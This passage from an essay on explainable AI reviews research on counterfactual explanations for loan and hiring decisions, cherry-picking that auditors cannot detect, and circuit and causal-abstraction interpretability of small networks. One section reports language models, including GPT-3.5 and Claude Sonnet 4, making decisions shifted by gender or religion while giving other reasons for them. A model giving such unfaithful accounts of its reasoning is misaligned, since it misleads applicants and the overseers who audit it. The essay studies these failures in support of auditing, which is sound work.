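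Someone has to choose the distance measure d, and the choice affects the explanation. In the previous section, the bank's formula was 0.5 × income + 1 × years employed, and an applicant with an income of 30 and two years of employment scored 17. If the bank approves anyone who scores 20, the applicant could gain the missing three points through €6,000 more income, three more years of employment, or a mixture of the two. When d is straight-line distance, with income in thousands of euros and employment in years, the smallest change that earns approval is a raise of €1,200 and another 2.4 years of work. If income is measured in tens of thousands instead, the smallest change is a raise of about €5,770 and another six weeks of work. The first result suggests that the bank refused the applicant because of a short employment history, while the second suggests that low pay was the reason.

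These counterfactuals all follow from one formula, so they don't conflict. They conflict only when someone presents one of them as the reason for the refusal. This can happen because the definition leaves a choice open.

The search also adds noise, because most programs don't try every possibility. DiCE, a widely used tool, has a random mode that changes one feature at a time, then two, then three, using values from other people in the training data. It stops at the first application the model approves, which can differ with the random seed.

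The number of valid answers grows quickly with the number of features. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, found more than 100 counterfactuals for each person in German Credit, the dataset behind Alice's case. Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou (2023), in *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, ran ten algorithms on one applicant from an Australian credit dataset and got widely varying explanations. There is also no agreed definition of a counterfactual explanation. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) lists properties one could require, such as that every query gets at least one answer, and shows that each compatible set of properties produces its own type of counterfactual.

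Counterfactuals also depend on the exact model. In an experiment by Bordt and colleagues on a typical German Credit applicant, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for a boosted-tree model also worked for a logistic regression. On a breast-cancer dataset, they found many counterfactuals that changed a single variable for a linear model, but none for a random forest with a similar error rate. Someone who spends a year following a bank's advice may therefore find that the bank has retrained its model and the advice no longer holds.

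Wachter and colleagues knew that many counterfactuals are possible, and suggested that a diverse set is often more informative than the single closest one. A diverse set would help Alice, who could pick the change that suits her, but somebody still has to decide which counterfactuals to include.

### How the ranking rule picks the reason

In *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, Hinns and colleagues work through a loan example with higher stakes. A model refuses a loan to a 30-year-old woman with an income of €25,000 and a temporary contract. A search finds five changed applications that the model would approve. The last column gives each one's straight-line distance from her application, with every feature scaled to run from 0 to 1.

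| Candidate | Income | Gender | Contract | Age | Features changed | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €28,000 | male | temporary | 30 | 2 | 1.044 |
| 2 | €30,000 | female | permanent | 35 | 3 | 1.500 |
| 3 | €26,000 | female | permanent | 31 | 3 | 1.025 |
| 4 | €35,000 | male | temporary | 32 | 3 | 1.470 |
| 5 | €30,000 | male | permanent | 35 | 4 | 1.803 |

A bank that prefers the fewest changes should report candidate 1, and the woman would learn that a man earning €3,000 more would have got the loan. If the bank prefers the shortest distance, it should report candidate 3, and she would learn that she would have got the loan if she had a permanent contract, earned €1,000 more and were a year older. Both rules are standard and easy to defend. The distance ranking is also sensitive to how the bank scales income. If it used a range of €100,000 instead of the €10,000 range among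 these applications, candidate 1 would be the nearest.

Hinns and colleagues define cherry-picking relative to a specification, which consists of the models F, the search methods M and a utility function that ranks the results. The models and methods together produce a set of admissible explanations for the applicant x,

E(x) = { m_f(x) : f ∈ F, m ∈ M },

where m_f(x) is the explanation that method m returns for model f. A tie-breaking rule ensures that exactly one of them ranks first. An explanation e is cherry-picked if rank(e) > 1 under the true specification. The best explanation is therefore identifiable for anyone who knows the specification, and the opportunity for abuse comes from outsiders not knowing it.

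The definition assumes that the specification is sound and that the provider fixed it without regard to the results. Without this assumption, the definition would be empty, because a bank that privately ranked explanations by how harmless they look would always be reporting its own first choice. A provider can also easily violate the assumption without being noticed. For example, a bank that has always preferred few changes could find candidate 1 at the top of its list, announce that it ranks by distance, and report candidate 3 instead. Hinns and colleagues call this "omittance".

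### What an auditor can detect

Hinns and colleagues distinguish three levels of auditor access. With full procedural access, the auditor has the provider's code, data, models, random seeds and stated ranking rule. With partial access, the auditor lacks some of these, such as the seeds or the model. With explanation-only access, the auditor has only the explanations, as when rejected applicants compare their letters.

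A test of full access used Adult, a dataset of census records, with a random forest and ten seeded runs of DiCE, which gave ten candidate explanations per person. The simulated provider secretly avoided explanations that changed sex, relationship or marital status. When the provider claimed to report the nearest candidate, the auditor could rerun the search and find nearer ones. But when the provider claimed to report the candidate with the fewest changes, the auditor found nothing wrong among the first ten people. Candidates often tied for the fewest changes, so the provider could usually pick one that left those three attributes alone. Among the first 100 people, eight explanations made more changes than the best available candidate.

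If 8% is the true rate and the auditor picks cases at random, a sample of ten will miss the manipulation 43% of the time (0.92¹⁰), and the auditor needs 36 cases to bring that below 5%. A larger sample would probably have caught this provider. It would not catch one who ran a hundred seeds and disclosed the ten that looked best, or one who chose the ranking rule afterwards. Even full procedural access detects so little because rerunning the disclosed code confirms that it could have produced the reported explanation but doesn't reveal the runs the provider discarded.

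An auditor without the random seeds might look for signs of manipulation in the quality of the explanations, such as whether they change more features than necessary. Hinns and colleagues compared runs of DiCE that could change any feature with runs that could not change the sensitive ones. They tried 50 seeds for the model and 50 for the search, and averaged the number of changed features over the same 500 people each time. In 25 of the 100 matched pairs, the restricted run changed fewer features than the unrestricted one. DiCE stops at its first success, so a narrower search sometimes avoids unnecessary changes. The restricted runs did no better in the other 75 pairs, so manipulation may well leave a trace on average, but an auditor gets only one run and has nothing to compare it with. The results also come from one dataset, one type of model and a generator that does very little optimisation.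 Manipulation would be harder to hide if the provider had to search exhaustively under a rule with few ties.

An auditor who has only the explanations, and can't rule out any model or method, has to treat every explanation as admissible and so can't show that a better one was available. Knowing the type of model helps. Suppose a bank claims to use a linear scorecard, but its letters tell women to earn more and men to earn less. A linear score gives income the same weight for everybody, so the letters can't all describe the claimed model. An auditor can expose cherry-picking by finding one better explanation, but has to rule out every alternative to clear a provider.

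*Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee, 2024) studies auditors and groups of users who pool the decisions and explanations they receive and check them for basic consistency. With many input features, the number of queries they need can be impractically large. *XAudit* (2022) has a more hopeful result for linear classifiers, where counterfactuals can reduce an audit of whether the model is sensitive to a feature to a single query. In the bank's formula, for example, the nearest counterfactual in the first choice of units added 1.2 to income and 2.4 to years employed. These changes are in the same ratio as the weights, 0.5 and 1, so one accurate answer reveals the relative weights of the whole model. However, the auditor has to know the distance measure and that the model is linear. The auditor also has to trust the provider to return the true nearest counterfactual, and that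 trust is usually missing in a dispute.

### When the bank and the applicant are opponents

Bordt and colleagues argue that auditors should not rely on such explanations. They distinguish cooperative settings, such as debugging, where everyone wants to understand the model, from adversarial ones, where the provider and the recipient of an explanation have opposing interests. For example, a bank explaining a refusal to a customer who may sue has an incentive to give an explanation that nobody can contest.

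Explanation software, they argue, can measure how far an applicant is from the boundary between approval and refusal, how steeply the model's output changes nearby, and how the applicant compares with other people. These are facts about the geometry of the model, and a complicated model has too many of them for any one to stand out as the reason. The provider can therefore choose among methods, settings, reference datasets and equally accurate models without falsifying anything. In one of their examples, the SHAP explanations of a classifier with 96% accuracy were hard to tell apart from those of the same classifier trained on random labels.

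Bordt and colleagues say that complicated models have no unique, true reason for a decision. That is too strong a claim about mechanisms, since the credit system with components A and B did have such a reason. It is more convincing as a claim about summaries, because nothing in the model determines which of a hundred true counterfactuals should go in the letter.

They also argue that checking an explanation tends to make it redundant. An examiner must be able to query the model even to establish that an explanation has anything to do with the decisions, and an examiner who can query the model can test it directly. Candidate 1 changed both gender and income, so it doesn't show whether changing gender alone would have been enough. The examiner can find out by submitting the woman's own application with only the gender changed, then with only the income changed. Doing this for thousands of applicants,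 or comparing error rates between groups, would reveal much more about discrimination than the bank's letters would. With full access to the code, the examiner could confirm that the bank had implemented its explanation method properly, but would still have no grounds for calling a different defensible method more correct.

The argument is strongest when the examiner already knows what to test. When there are dozens of features and many combinations of them to test, an explanation can at least suggest where to look. Bordt and colleagues leave open how much an examiner can establish with queries alone. But providers can build models specifically to mislead explanation tools, which is another reason to let the examiner design the tests.

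### Cooperative uses and fixed procedures

Bordt and colleagues accept that post-hoc explanations are useful for debugging, where having many counterfactuals can help, for scientific research and, to a degree, for medical diagnosis. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) defends them more broadly. It accepts that they only approximate how a system works, but argues that they can still improve users' functional understanding, make teams of clinicians and AI more accurate, and help clinicians justify their decisions. The first two benefits don't require a unique explanation. A doctor who discovers that a diagnosis depends on an irrelevant entry in the record has learned something useful, even if another explanation would have revealed it too. Justification is more doubtful, because a clinician who can choose among several explanations may choose the one that supports a decision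 already made.

For disputes, Hinns and colleagues would take the choice of explanation away from the provider. They recommend that regulators and industries agree on ranking rules, search methods, reporting protocols and a policy on random seeds for each field. Providers should also state their computing budget in evaluations of the model, since a faster machine covers more of the search in the same time. Under such rules, any analyst who explained why the woman was refused would report the same candidate. But if the agreed ranking rule were shortest distance, with the scaling in the table, they would all report candidate 3, and none of their explanations would reveal the role of gender.

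Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, argue that one counterfactual can't serve every purpose. An applicant who wants a better result next time needs to hear about things that can change, such as savings, while one who wants to challenge the decision needs to hear about things that should not have mattered, such as race, which mostly can't be changed. Suppose the smallest change that would have got Kenji hired is another year of experience, but he would also have been hired if he were white. Huang and Grote hold that he may rely on the second counterfactual even though it isn't the smallest change, provided the feature is inadmissible and the effect is robust enough to warrant a review.

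To rule out such challenges, a provider would have to check combinations of attributes as well as single ones. Changing only a rejected applicant's gender or only her race might not have got her an interview, even though changing both would have. With n attributes that each have one alternative value, there are 2ⁿ − 1 combinations to try, or 3 for two attributes and 31 for five. Even a true counterfactual doesn't always establish discrimination. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder and whom employers rejected after personality tests. Even if a higher test score would have got him an interview, he also has to show that the disorder lowered his score and was irrelevant to the job.

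They propose letting applicants test a limited number of counterfactuals of their own. Applicants have a motive to look for problems, and this would let them choose what to test. It is a small version of the direct testing that Bordt and colleagues recommend. How well it works would depend on the limit, since someone with five queries and 31 combinations to check could easily miss the one that matters.

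### Written reasons from language models

A language model that screens applicants can produce a fluent reason for every decision, and often several reasons would fit the same decision. Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026), in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, distinguish incomplete reasons, which leave out something that influenced the answer, from unsound ones, which cite something that did not influence it.

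They illustrate incompleteness with an earlier experiment by Matton and colleagues on GPT-3.5, a much older model. Given a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman applying for a nursing job, the model chose the woman 74% of the time. When only the genders were swapped, it chose the older candidate, now a woman, 70% of the time. A typical explanation cited the younger woman's problem-solving skills in the first version and the older woman's experience in the second. Over 100 trials, no explanation attributed the choice to gender. A reviewer who read only one explanation would have had little reason to object.

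Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, found the same pattern in seven models released in 2025. Their software wrote pairs of applications that differed in one respect and checked whether the decision changed. In one pair that differed only in a sentence about religious affiliation, Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one application and approved the other. In its reasoning, the same debt-to-income ratio was decisive in the rejection but outweighed by good credit in the approval. Over 2,500 applications, a minority religion raised the approval rate by 3.7 percentage points, and religion was cited in the reasoning in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed. In hiring, factors seldom cited in the reasoning shifted decisions by about 3 to 5 percentage points. Some of the automatically written pairs may differ in more ways than intended, although a filter removed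 42% of the candidate factors for this and similar faults.

Checking that a model's reasons agree with its decision and the file may catch bad ones. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, did this for four models that screened résumés for 14 jobs, comparing the justifications before and after somebody tried to get the decision overturned. The decision reversed in 93 comparisons, and every time the new justification had a new problem, such as recording a missing qualification as met. Only 8 justifications had a new problem in the 2,098 comparisons where the decision stayed the same.

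The first result is almost automatic, because the résumé had not changed and an accurate assessment of it could hardly support the opposite decision. The second is reassuring about the records but is little evidence of what caused the decisions. If a model rejected a candidate because of her name and then cited a requirement that she did fail to meet, the stated reason would still agree with both the résumé and the decision. Roy and colleagues say that their audit covers observable consistency and does not establish whether an explanation represents the model's internal computation. An employer may still want to judge whether a stated reason justifies the decision, but that is a separate question from what caused it.

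A more demanding test is to change the facts an explanation cites and run the model again. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) applies this test to language models that match patients to clinical trials. When a model judged a patient ineligible, the researchers edited the record so that the stated obstacles no longer applied. If those obstacles were the model's only real reasons, it should then have judged the patient eligible. Depending on the system, the decision changed in 26.6% to 65.0% of the edited cases that passed a validity check. Asking one system to list every change needed for eligibility raised its rate only from 48.9% to 57.7%. A clinician judged about 80% of a sample of the edits valid, so faulty edits could explain at most roughly 20 percentage points of the shortfall from 100%.

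A stated reason can be true even if changing it leaves the decision the same. If a patient fails two criteria and each is enough to exclude them, correcting only one leaves the patient ineligible, as with components A and B in the credit system. The test measures whether a list of reasons is both correct and complete, so a failure could mean that a listed reason is wrong or that another is missing.

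A changed decision also does not prove that the stated reason was genuine. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, asked six open models to choose between encyclopedia entries and to name a fact that a rejected entry lacked. About 32% of the specific complaints were wrong because the entry contained the fact. In the remaining usable cases, Rastogi added either a sentence that supplied the fact or an irrelevant sentence of about the same length. When three of the models chose among four options, cases in which only the relevant sentence switched the choice to the edited entry were 3.57 times as common as cases in which only the irrelevant sentence did. This result did not replicate with the other three models, or when the first three had six options.

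The strongest effect in the experiment came from irrelevant edits. When Rastogi added an irrelevant sentence to one of six options, the model chose that option more often if it had just criticised it than if it had not mentioned it. Editing itself may therefore cause some of the changed decisions in any test of this kind, so an auditor who uses one should include irrelevant edits as a control.

Luo and colleagues try to make the decision match the stated reason. Their software removes everything from the application that the first explanation did not cite, then has the model decide again. In the nursing example, it would remove the candidates' genders. In a test with misleading hints planted in the questions, the correlation between what influenced the answers and what the explanations cited rose from 0.27 to 0.87 for one model and from 0.34 to 0.92 for another. But the second decision may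 differ from the first, so the method can't explain a refusal that an applicant has already received. It also doesn't filter out unsound reasons, since anything the first explanation cited stays in the application, whether or not it had any influence.

*Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* proposes VERDICT, a system in which a logical solver, rather than a language model, decides whether a patient qualifies for a trial. Ordinary language-model matchers reached the correct decision in only 71–81% of cases, even when given an explicit policy for handling each piece of missing information that determined what the decision should be. VERDICT uses a language model only to translate the trial's criteria and the patient's record into logical formulas. The solver then makes the decision and finds a smallest set of facts that would have to change to reverse it.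 These conditions determine the decision as long as the translation is right. Translation errors affected 10 of 363 decisions in one test, which used synthetic records that are probably tidier than real hospital notes.

Even then, there may be more than one reason. Suppose a trial accepts patients with either of two test results, and a patient has neither. Changing either result would make the patient eligible. Both changes are equally small, and the solver returns one of them.

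## Counting every explanation of a small network

An analyst who finds one good explanation of a large model usually can't tell how many others would pass the same tests. Méloux and colleagues avoided this problem by training networks small enough to let them check every candidate explanation. The networks computed Boolean functions, which turn inputs of 0 or 1 into an output of 0 or 1. Their main example was XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

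A bank might use XOR to catch inconsistent applications. Let P be 1 if an applicant's payroll record shows a job, and T be 1 if the tax record shows one. The bank flags anyone whose records disagree. Here are two ways to compute the flag:

(P or T) and not (P and T)

(P and not T) or (T and not P)

| P | T | P or T | P and T | P and not T | T and not P | Flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
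| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The formulas always give the same flag, but they describe different mechanisms. Only a system that runs the second formula has a separate part that detects a payroll record without a matching tax record, and the bank could switch that part off without changing the rest. When an applicant has a job in both records, the two intermediate results in the first formula are both 1 and one cancels the other, while in the second formula both are 0.

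### Finding a circuit, then interpreting it

Researchers tend to explain a network's behaviour in one of two ways. One, which Méloux and colleagues call "where-then-what", is to look for a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and then work out what its neurons compute.

For example, an invented network has two hidden neurons, M and N. M outputs the average of P and T. N outputs 1 if P and T are both 1, and 0 otherwise. The network then calculates 2M − 2N and flags the applicant if the result is above 0.5.

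| P | T | M | N | 2M − 2N | Flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Circuit error measures how much a circuit's behaviour differs from the network's when everything outside the circuit is switched off. For a Boolean function, it can be the share of inputs on which the circuit and the network disagree. If we set N to 0, the results become 0, 1, 1 and 2, so the circuit wrongly flags the applicant with two job records, and its error is 0.25. If we set M to 0, the circuit never flags anyone, and its error is 0.5. Only the circuit with both neurons has an error of 0.

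In their XOR network, Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits with an error of 0.

Circuit error depends on how analysts switch neurons off. Niels and Iván point out in *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* that some components output the same non-zero number for every input in the task. Setting such a component to zero can ruin the output, while replacing its value with the one from another input changes nothing. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* reports that the two methods gave completely conflicting results for the same neurons in a language model. Analysts can settle this by agreeing on a method, but that wouldn't have helped with the XOR network, where all 85 circuits passed the same test.

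Next, we interpret the circuit by translating each neuron's activations into 0s and 1s, so that we can read the neuron as a logic gate. The translation is a consistent mapping if, for every input, the gates produce the same 0s and 1s as the translated activations. In the invented network, N is already 0 or 1, but M takes the values 0, 0.5 and 1. If we read 0 as "0" and anything higher as "1", M computes "P or T". The output is then "M and not N", which is the first XOR formula, and the mapping is consistent.

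If we read only the value 1 as "1", M and N both compute "P and T". Both neurons are then "0" for an applicant with no job records and for an applicant with one, although the network flags only the second applicant. A logic gate can't give different outputs for the same inputs, so this mapping is inconsistent.

Requiring consistency does not rule out strange interpretations. Suppose we read M's middle value, 0.5, as "1" and its two extreme values as "0". M then appears to detect the mismatch by itself, while the output copies M and ignores N. This interpretation agrees with every row of the table, so the same circuit has two consistent interpretations that assign N incompatible roles.

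The 85 circuits in the XOR network had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, which gives about 45,500 explanations of a function with four possible inputs.

### Proposing an algorithm, then looking for it

The other strategy, "what-then-where", starts with a candidate algorithm and searches for a place in the network that carries it out. The usual score is interchange-intervention accuracy, from Geiger and colleagues (2022). To compute it, the analyst takes a value that one part of the network had on a donor input, copies it into a run on another input, and makes the matching swap in the algorithm. The accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

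Suppose an analyst thinks the invented network computes the first formula, with "P or T" in neuron M and "P and T" in neuron N, and tests this with an applicant who has no job records and a donor who has only a tax record. Copying the donor's value of "P or T" into the algorithm changes that value from 0 to 1, and the algorithm now flags the applicant. Copying the donor's value of M into the network changes M from 0 to 0.5, which raises the result to 1, so the network now flags the applicant too. The outputs match for all 16 pairings of applicant and donor, so the accuracy for this variable is 1. If the analyst had looked for "P or T" in neuron N instead, only 6 of the 16 swaps would have matched.

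The strange reading of M also fails this test. If M detected mismatches and the output copied it, copying M from a donor with two job records into a run for an applicant with none should leave the applicant unflagged. Instead, M goes from 0 to 1, the result is 2, and the network flags the applicant. This reading is correct for 11 of the 16 swaps. Interchange-intervention accuracy is a more demanding standard than a consistent mapping because the swaps create combinations of internal values that never occur in ordinary use.

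Méloux and colleagues tested two algorithms on their XOR network and looked for minimal mappings, which include no unnecessary neurons. They found 159 with perfect accuracy, including some for each algorithm, so the search didn't single out one explanation. An analyst who started with either algorithm could therefore have reported a perfect match and stopped, without learning that the other algorithm also matched perfectly.

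The 159 mappings are a lower bound on the explanations this strategy would accept, since there are other ways to compute XOR. Perfect scores would be much easier to get if an analyst put no limits on the alignment map (the function that translates the network's internal states into the algorithm's variables). By contrast, the 85 circuits come from a complete search of the network, so 85 is the exact number under that standard.

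### Larger networks and different training

Méloux and colleagues found that the number of explanations grew rapidly with the width of the network's layers. When they widened the layers from two neurons to five, the median number of candidates that passed rose from 38 to about 910,000 in one of their counts, and from 8 to about 3,700 in another.

Wider networks contain many more possible circuits, so some growth is expected. A network with two inputs, two hidden layers and one output has 10 connections if its hidden layers are two neurons wide, and 40 if they are five wide. The number of possible subsets of connections rises from 1,024 to about 1.1 trillion. Even if only a tiny fraction of them reproduce the behaviour, there can be many circuits. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) uses this observation in an existence proof for language models. There are so many subsets that some must barely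 overlap yet add up to nearly the same result, and the small difference doesn't change the network's decision if the decision has some margin.

Multiple explanations also remained every time Méloux and colleagues changed the training. They varied how low the training error had to be before they stopped, added noise to the training, and trained single networks on several Boolean functions at once. Each change could plausibly have reduced the number of explanations. For example, noise might remove fragile solutions, and a network that has to compute several functions has fewer neurons to spare for duplicates.

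They also searched part of a network that classifies digits and found 3,209 valid circuits. The whole network has at least that many, because they didn't search the rest of it. This is some evidence that the result doesn't depend on Boolean functions, though a digit classifier is still far smaller than the systems anyone would audit.

*Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, a 2026 workshop paper, examines when equivalent circuits appear. It also uses small networks trained on Boolean tasks, and confirms that networks with wider hidden layers have significantly more equivalent circuits. Two training methods that encourage sparse or non-overlapping representations, L1 regularisation (which penalises large weights) and orthogonalisation, correlated only weakly with uniqueness.

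Task complexity was a much better predictor. When the task was simpler, the networks had a single causal pathway but more redundant circuits. A network with one real route from input to output can therefore still have many circuits that pass the usual test. This means an auditor can't assume that a simple decision rule will have a simple, unique explanation, especially if a large network learned the rule.

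### Are the explanations really different?

A count of 45,500 explanations is less alarming if most of them are the same explanation written in different ways, and some may well be. In the invented network, we could call M's low value "1" and its high value "0". M would then compute "neither P nor T", and the output would be "not M and not N", but the mechanism would be the same. We can relabel each internal neuron in this way, so a circuit with six of them has 2⁶ = 64 versions of every interpretation. If all of these versions were in the count, dividing the 535.8 interpretations per circuit by 64 would still leave an auditor about eight to choose from.

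Circuits can differ trivially too. When one circuit contains another, the larger one may only add idle neurons. Simple tasks led to one pathway and many redundant circuits, which suggests that this happens often.

But padding can't explain all of the circuits. *How far can observation take us*, an online post from a series that follows up the work of Méloux and colleagues, repeats the search on an even smaller XOR network, with two hidden layers of two neurons each. Several sets of neurons reproduced XOR perfectly, and many were not subsets of one another. Each set also had several versions, with different connections between the same neurons.

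Relabelling also can't explain why two algorithms both matched the original XOR network if the algorithms really are different, as the two formulas for the bank's flag are. Under "P or T", the applicant with no job records gets a different value from the other three, while under "P and not T", the applicant with only a payroll record does. Renaming 0 and 1 doesn't change which applicant differs from the rest, so it can't turn one formula into the other.

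A general rule for when two interpretations count as the same could shrink the counts considerably. Sun and Toneva (2026) propose one in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, with necessary and sufficient conditions based on how similar the models' internal representations are. There is a precedent in research on modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock face). Researchers had described apparently different algorithms in networks trained on this task, but *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition* argues that the networks converge to one algorithmic and geometric solution, whatever their architecture, random seed or training settings.

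That result concerns different networks that learned the same task, whereas Méloux and colleagues counted explanations of a single network. Still, it suggests that analysts should check whether two explanations are incompatible before reporting a conflict, for instance by looking for an intervention on which they predict different outputs. The bank's two formulas are incompatible by this test. If both records show a job, forcing "P and T" to 0 raises a flag under the first formula. The second formula doesn't compute "P and T", and setting either of its intermediate results to 0 doesn't change its output.

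### Choosing the smallest circuit

An analyst could shorten the list by choosing the circuit with the fewest connections, just as scientists often prefer the simplest theory that fits the data, but more than one circuit may remain. In the small XOR network, *How far can observation take us* found two perfect circuits with the same number of connections in different places.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, explain where such ties come from. They divide circuits into three kinds of gate, according to what happens when one cuts the connections into a neuron:

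- An AND gate stops working if any one of its inputs is cut.
- An OR gate works as long as one input remains.
- An ADDER gate loses part of its effect with each cut.

They prove that any smallest circuit that reproduces the behaviour as well as possible contains all the inputs to the AND and ADDER gates, but only one input to each OR gate, which can be any of them. With one two-input OR gate, there are two such circuits, and with ten there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

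The credit system from earlier, which refuses a loan if either A or B is 1, is an OR gate of this kind. Preferring small circuits eliminated the right answer there, the circuit with both components, which is worse than leaving a tie. This can happen whenever a network has redundant parts.

It isn't even obvious how to check that a circuit is as small as possible. Niels and Iván examine a common test of minimality, which requires every component to affect performance, at least after some others have been removed. They imagine a network in which component A does the whole task, while two other components always output −1 and +1, which cancel out. Removing only one of these two spoils the output, so both seem necessary and the full set of three passes the test. But A alone also passes it, as well as the standard tests of whether a circuit reproduces the behaviour and includes everything relevant.

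Testing groups of components would expose the useless pair but would require many more tests. An analyst who treated the pair as a single component would notice immediately that it does nothing. The set of explanations that pass can therefore depend on how finely the network is divided, which the definition leaves to the analyst.

### Testing the parts left outside

Circuit error tests what a circuit can do by itself. It doesn't show that the excluded parts don't matter when the whole network is running. Someone who says that "A alone" explains a refusal is also claiming that B doesn't matter, and that claim needs a separate test.

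Niels and Iván discuss a version of this problem in which one component backs up another. One part of a task needs component A. The other part needs B₁ or B₂, but B₁ normally suppresses B₂, which takes over only if B₁ fails. The circuits {A, B₁} and {A, B₂} both reproduce the behaviour and contain nothing superfluous. Both fail a completeness test, which knocks the same components out of the circuit and the full network and compares how the two then behave. Knocking out B₁ damages the circuit {A, B₁}, but the full network switches to B₂ and still does the task. Among the circuits that can do the task, only {A, B₁, B₂} passes.

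Niels and Iván think there are arguments both for and against requiring an explanation to include backups. Whether it should include them seems to depend on its purpose. If Alice wants to know what led to her refusal, a backup that was inactive at the time is irrelevant. But a bank that plans to repair the system by removing B₁ needs to know about its backup, B₂.

The follow-up series applied progressively stronger tests to the small XOR network, where circuits 34 and 44 were the leading candidates. Comparing inputs and outputs didn't distinguish them, even with noisy inputs or values far outside the normal range, such as 10 in place of 1. When the network had been trained without noise, the tests gave conflicting results. Circuit 44 handled noise better than circuit 47, but circuit 47 did better on unfamiliar inputs.

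The next test in *Poking and editing the circuits* changed the values of individual neurons. When the neurons were inside the circuit and the new values were in their normal range, circuit 34 predicted the network's response slightly better than circuit 44. Changing neurons outside the circuits had little effect at normal values, as expected if those neurons don't matter, but extreme values disrupted the behaviour for every circuit. This is arguably weak evidence against the circuits, because a neuron may never take such values in use. Still, it shows that the neurons outside the circuits could be ignored only within a certain range of values.

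*Comparing Across Possible Worlds* finally singled out one set of neurons, circuit 34. Its test swaps values between runs on two different inputs, either for the whole circuit or for everything outside it. Several circuits got perfect scores when the test measured whether the circuit's own values could restore or destroy the behaviour, but circuit 34 alone scored highest when the swaps involved the neurons outside the circuit. In the credit system, forcing B to 1 likewise ruled out "A alone" by changing a variable outside that explanation.

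Even so, the explanation was not unique. The leading versions of circuit 34 all got the same score. This was probably unavoidable, because they have the same neurons but different connections, and the swaps replace the values of neurons. Distinguishing between the versions requires intervening on the connections.

Chen and colleagues combine two searches to find every input to every gate. One starts from a normal run and corrupts connections. It finds all the inputs to AND gates but can miss some inputs to OR gates, because the remaining inputs compensate. The other starts from a corrupted run and restores connections. It finds all the inputs to OR gates but can miss some inputs to AND gates. Both searches find the inputs to ADDER gates. Requiring only that a circuit be complete would still allow several circuits, because any one input from each AND gate would be enough. A circuit that must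 also reproduce the behaviour needs every input to every gate, so only one circuit qualifies.

This is a good reason to require both properties, and it avoids testing every combination of components, which quickly becomes impossible in a large network. But it works only as well as the division into gates. If one search keeps many more connections than the other, some ADDER gates will look like AND or OR gates. Even a complete list of connections doesn't determine what the neurons compute, so multiple interpretations are still possible.

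The tests so far also cover only the inputs and internal values that somebody tried. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) replaces samples with proofs that a circuit matches the network over continuous ranges of inputs and of values for the parts outside the circuit. Such a proof would rule out circuits that agree with the network on four inputs but diverge between them. The method can also guarantee several forms of minimality, but even when nothing can be removed from a circuit, a different circuit might also work. In the credit system, for example, neither "A alone" nor "B alone" has any removable parts.

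## Matching a network to an algorithm, and the assumptions that requires

An analyst who proposes an algorithm for a network must also specify how to read the algorithm's variables from the network's internal states. In the small network with neurons M and N, each variable corresponded to a single neuron. Larger networks usually spread a variable over many neurons, so analysts use an alignment map to recover it. The number of algorithms that fit a network depends heavily on which maps the analyst allows.

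### Causal abstraction

The usual standard for a match is causal abstraction. Suppose an analyst intervenes on a network, lets it run, and translates the resulting state into the algorithm's variables. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if running it with the matching intervention gives the same values. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write this as

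τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i)),

where L is the network, H is the algorithm, i is an intervention on the network, ω(i) is the matching intervention on the algorithm, and τ translates the network's state into the algorithm's variables. The condition has to hold for every intervention the analyst allows, so it demands much more than matching outputs. In practice, analysts mostly test swaps from a donor input and report the interchange-intervention accuracy from the previous section.

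Distributed alignment search, which Atticus Geiger and others published in 2024, learns the map from such swaps. The analyst first reserves some coordinates of the translated state for each variable. The software then takes an input and a donor, and works out what the algorithm would output if one of its variables had the donor's value. It makes the matching swap in the network:

h′ = φ⁻¹( φ(h), with the reserved coordinates taken from φ(h_donor) ).

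Here φ is the alignment map, h and h_donor are the states of a layer on the two inputs, and h′ is the state that the rest of the network receives. The map has to be reversible so that the software can put the altered state back. If the network's output differs from the algorithm's, the software adjusts φ and leaves the network unchanged. After many swaps, the analyst measures how often the two outputs match on new swaps. Training compares only final outputs, so nothing directly checks that the reserved coordinates hold the variable.

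Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, compare three kinds of map:

- An identity map leaves the neurons as they are, so each variable must have its own set of neurons.
- A linear map rotates the space of internal states, so a variable can be a weighted mixture of neurons.
- A non-linear map can also bend the space. Sutter and colleagues use a reversible neural network for this, which becomes more flexible as they add layers.

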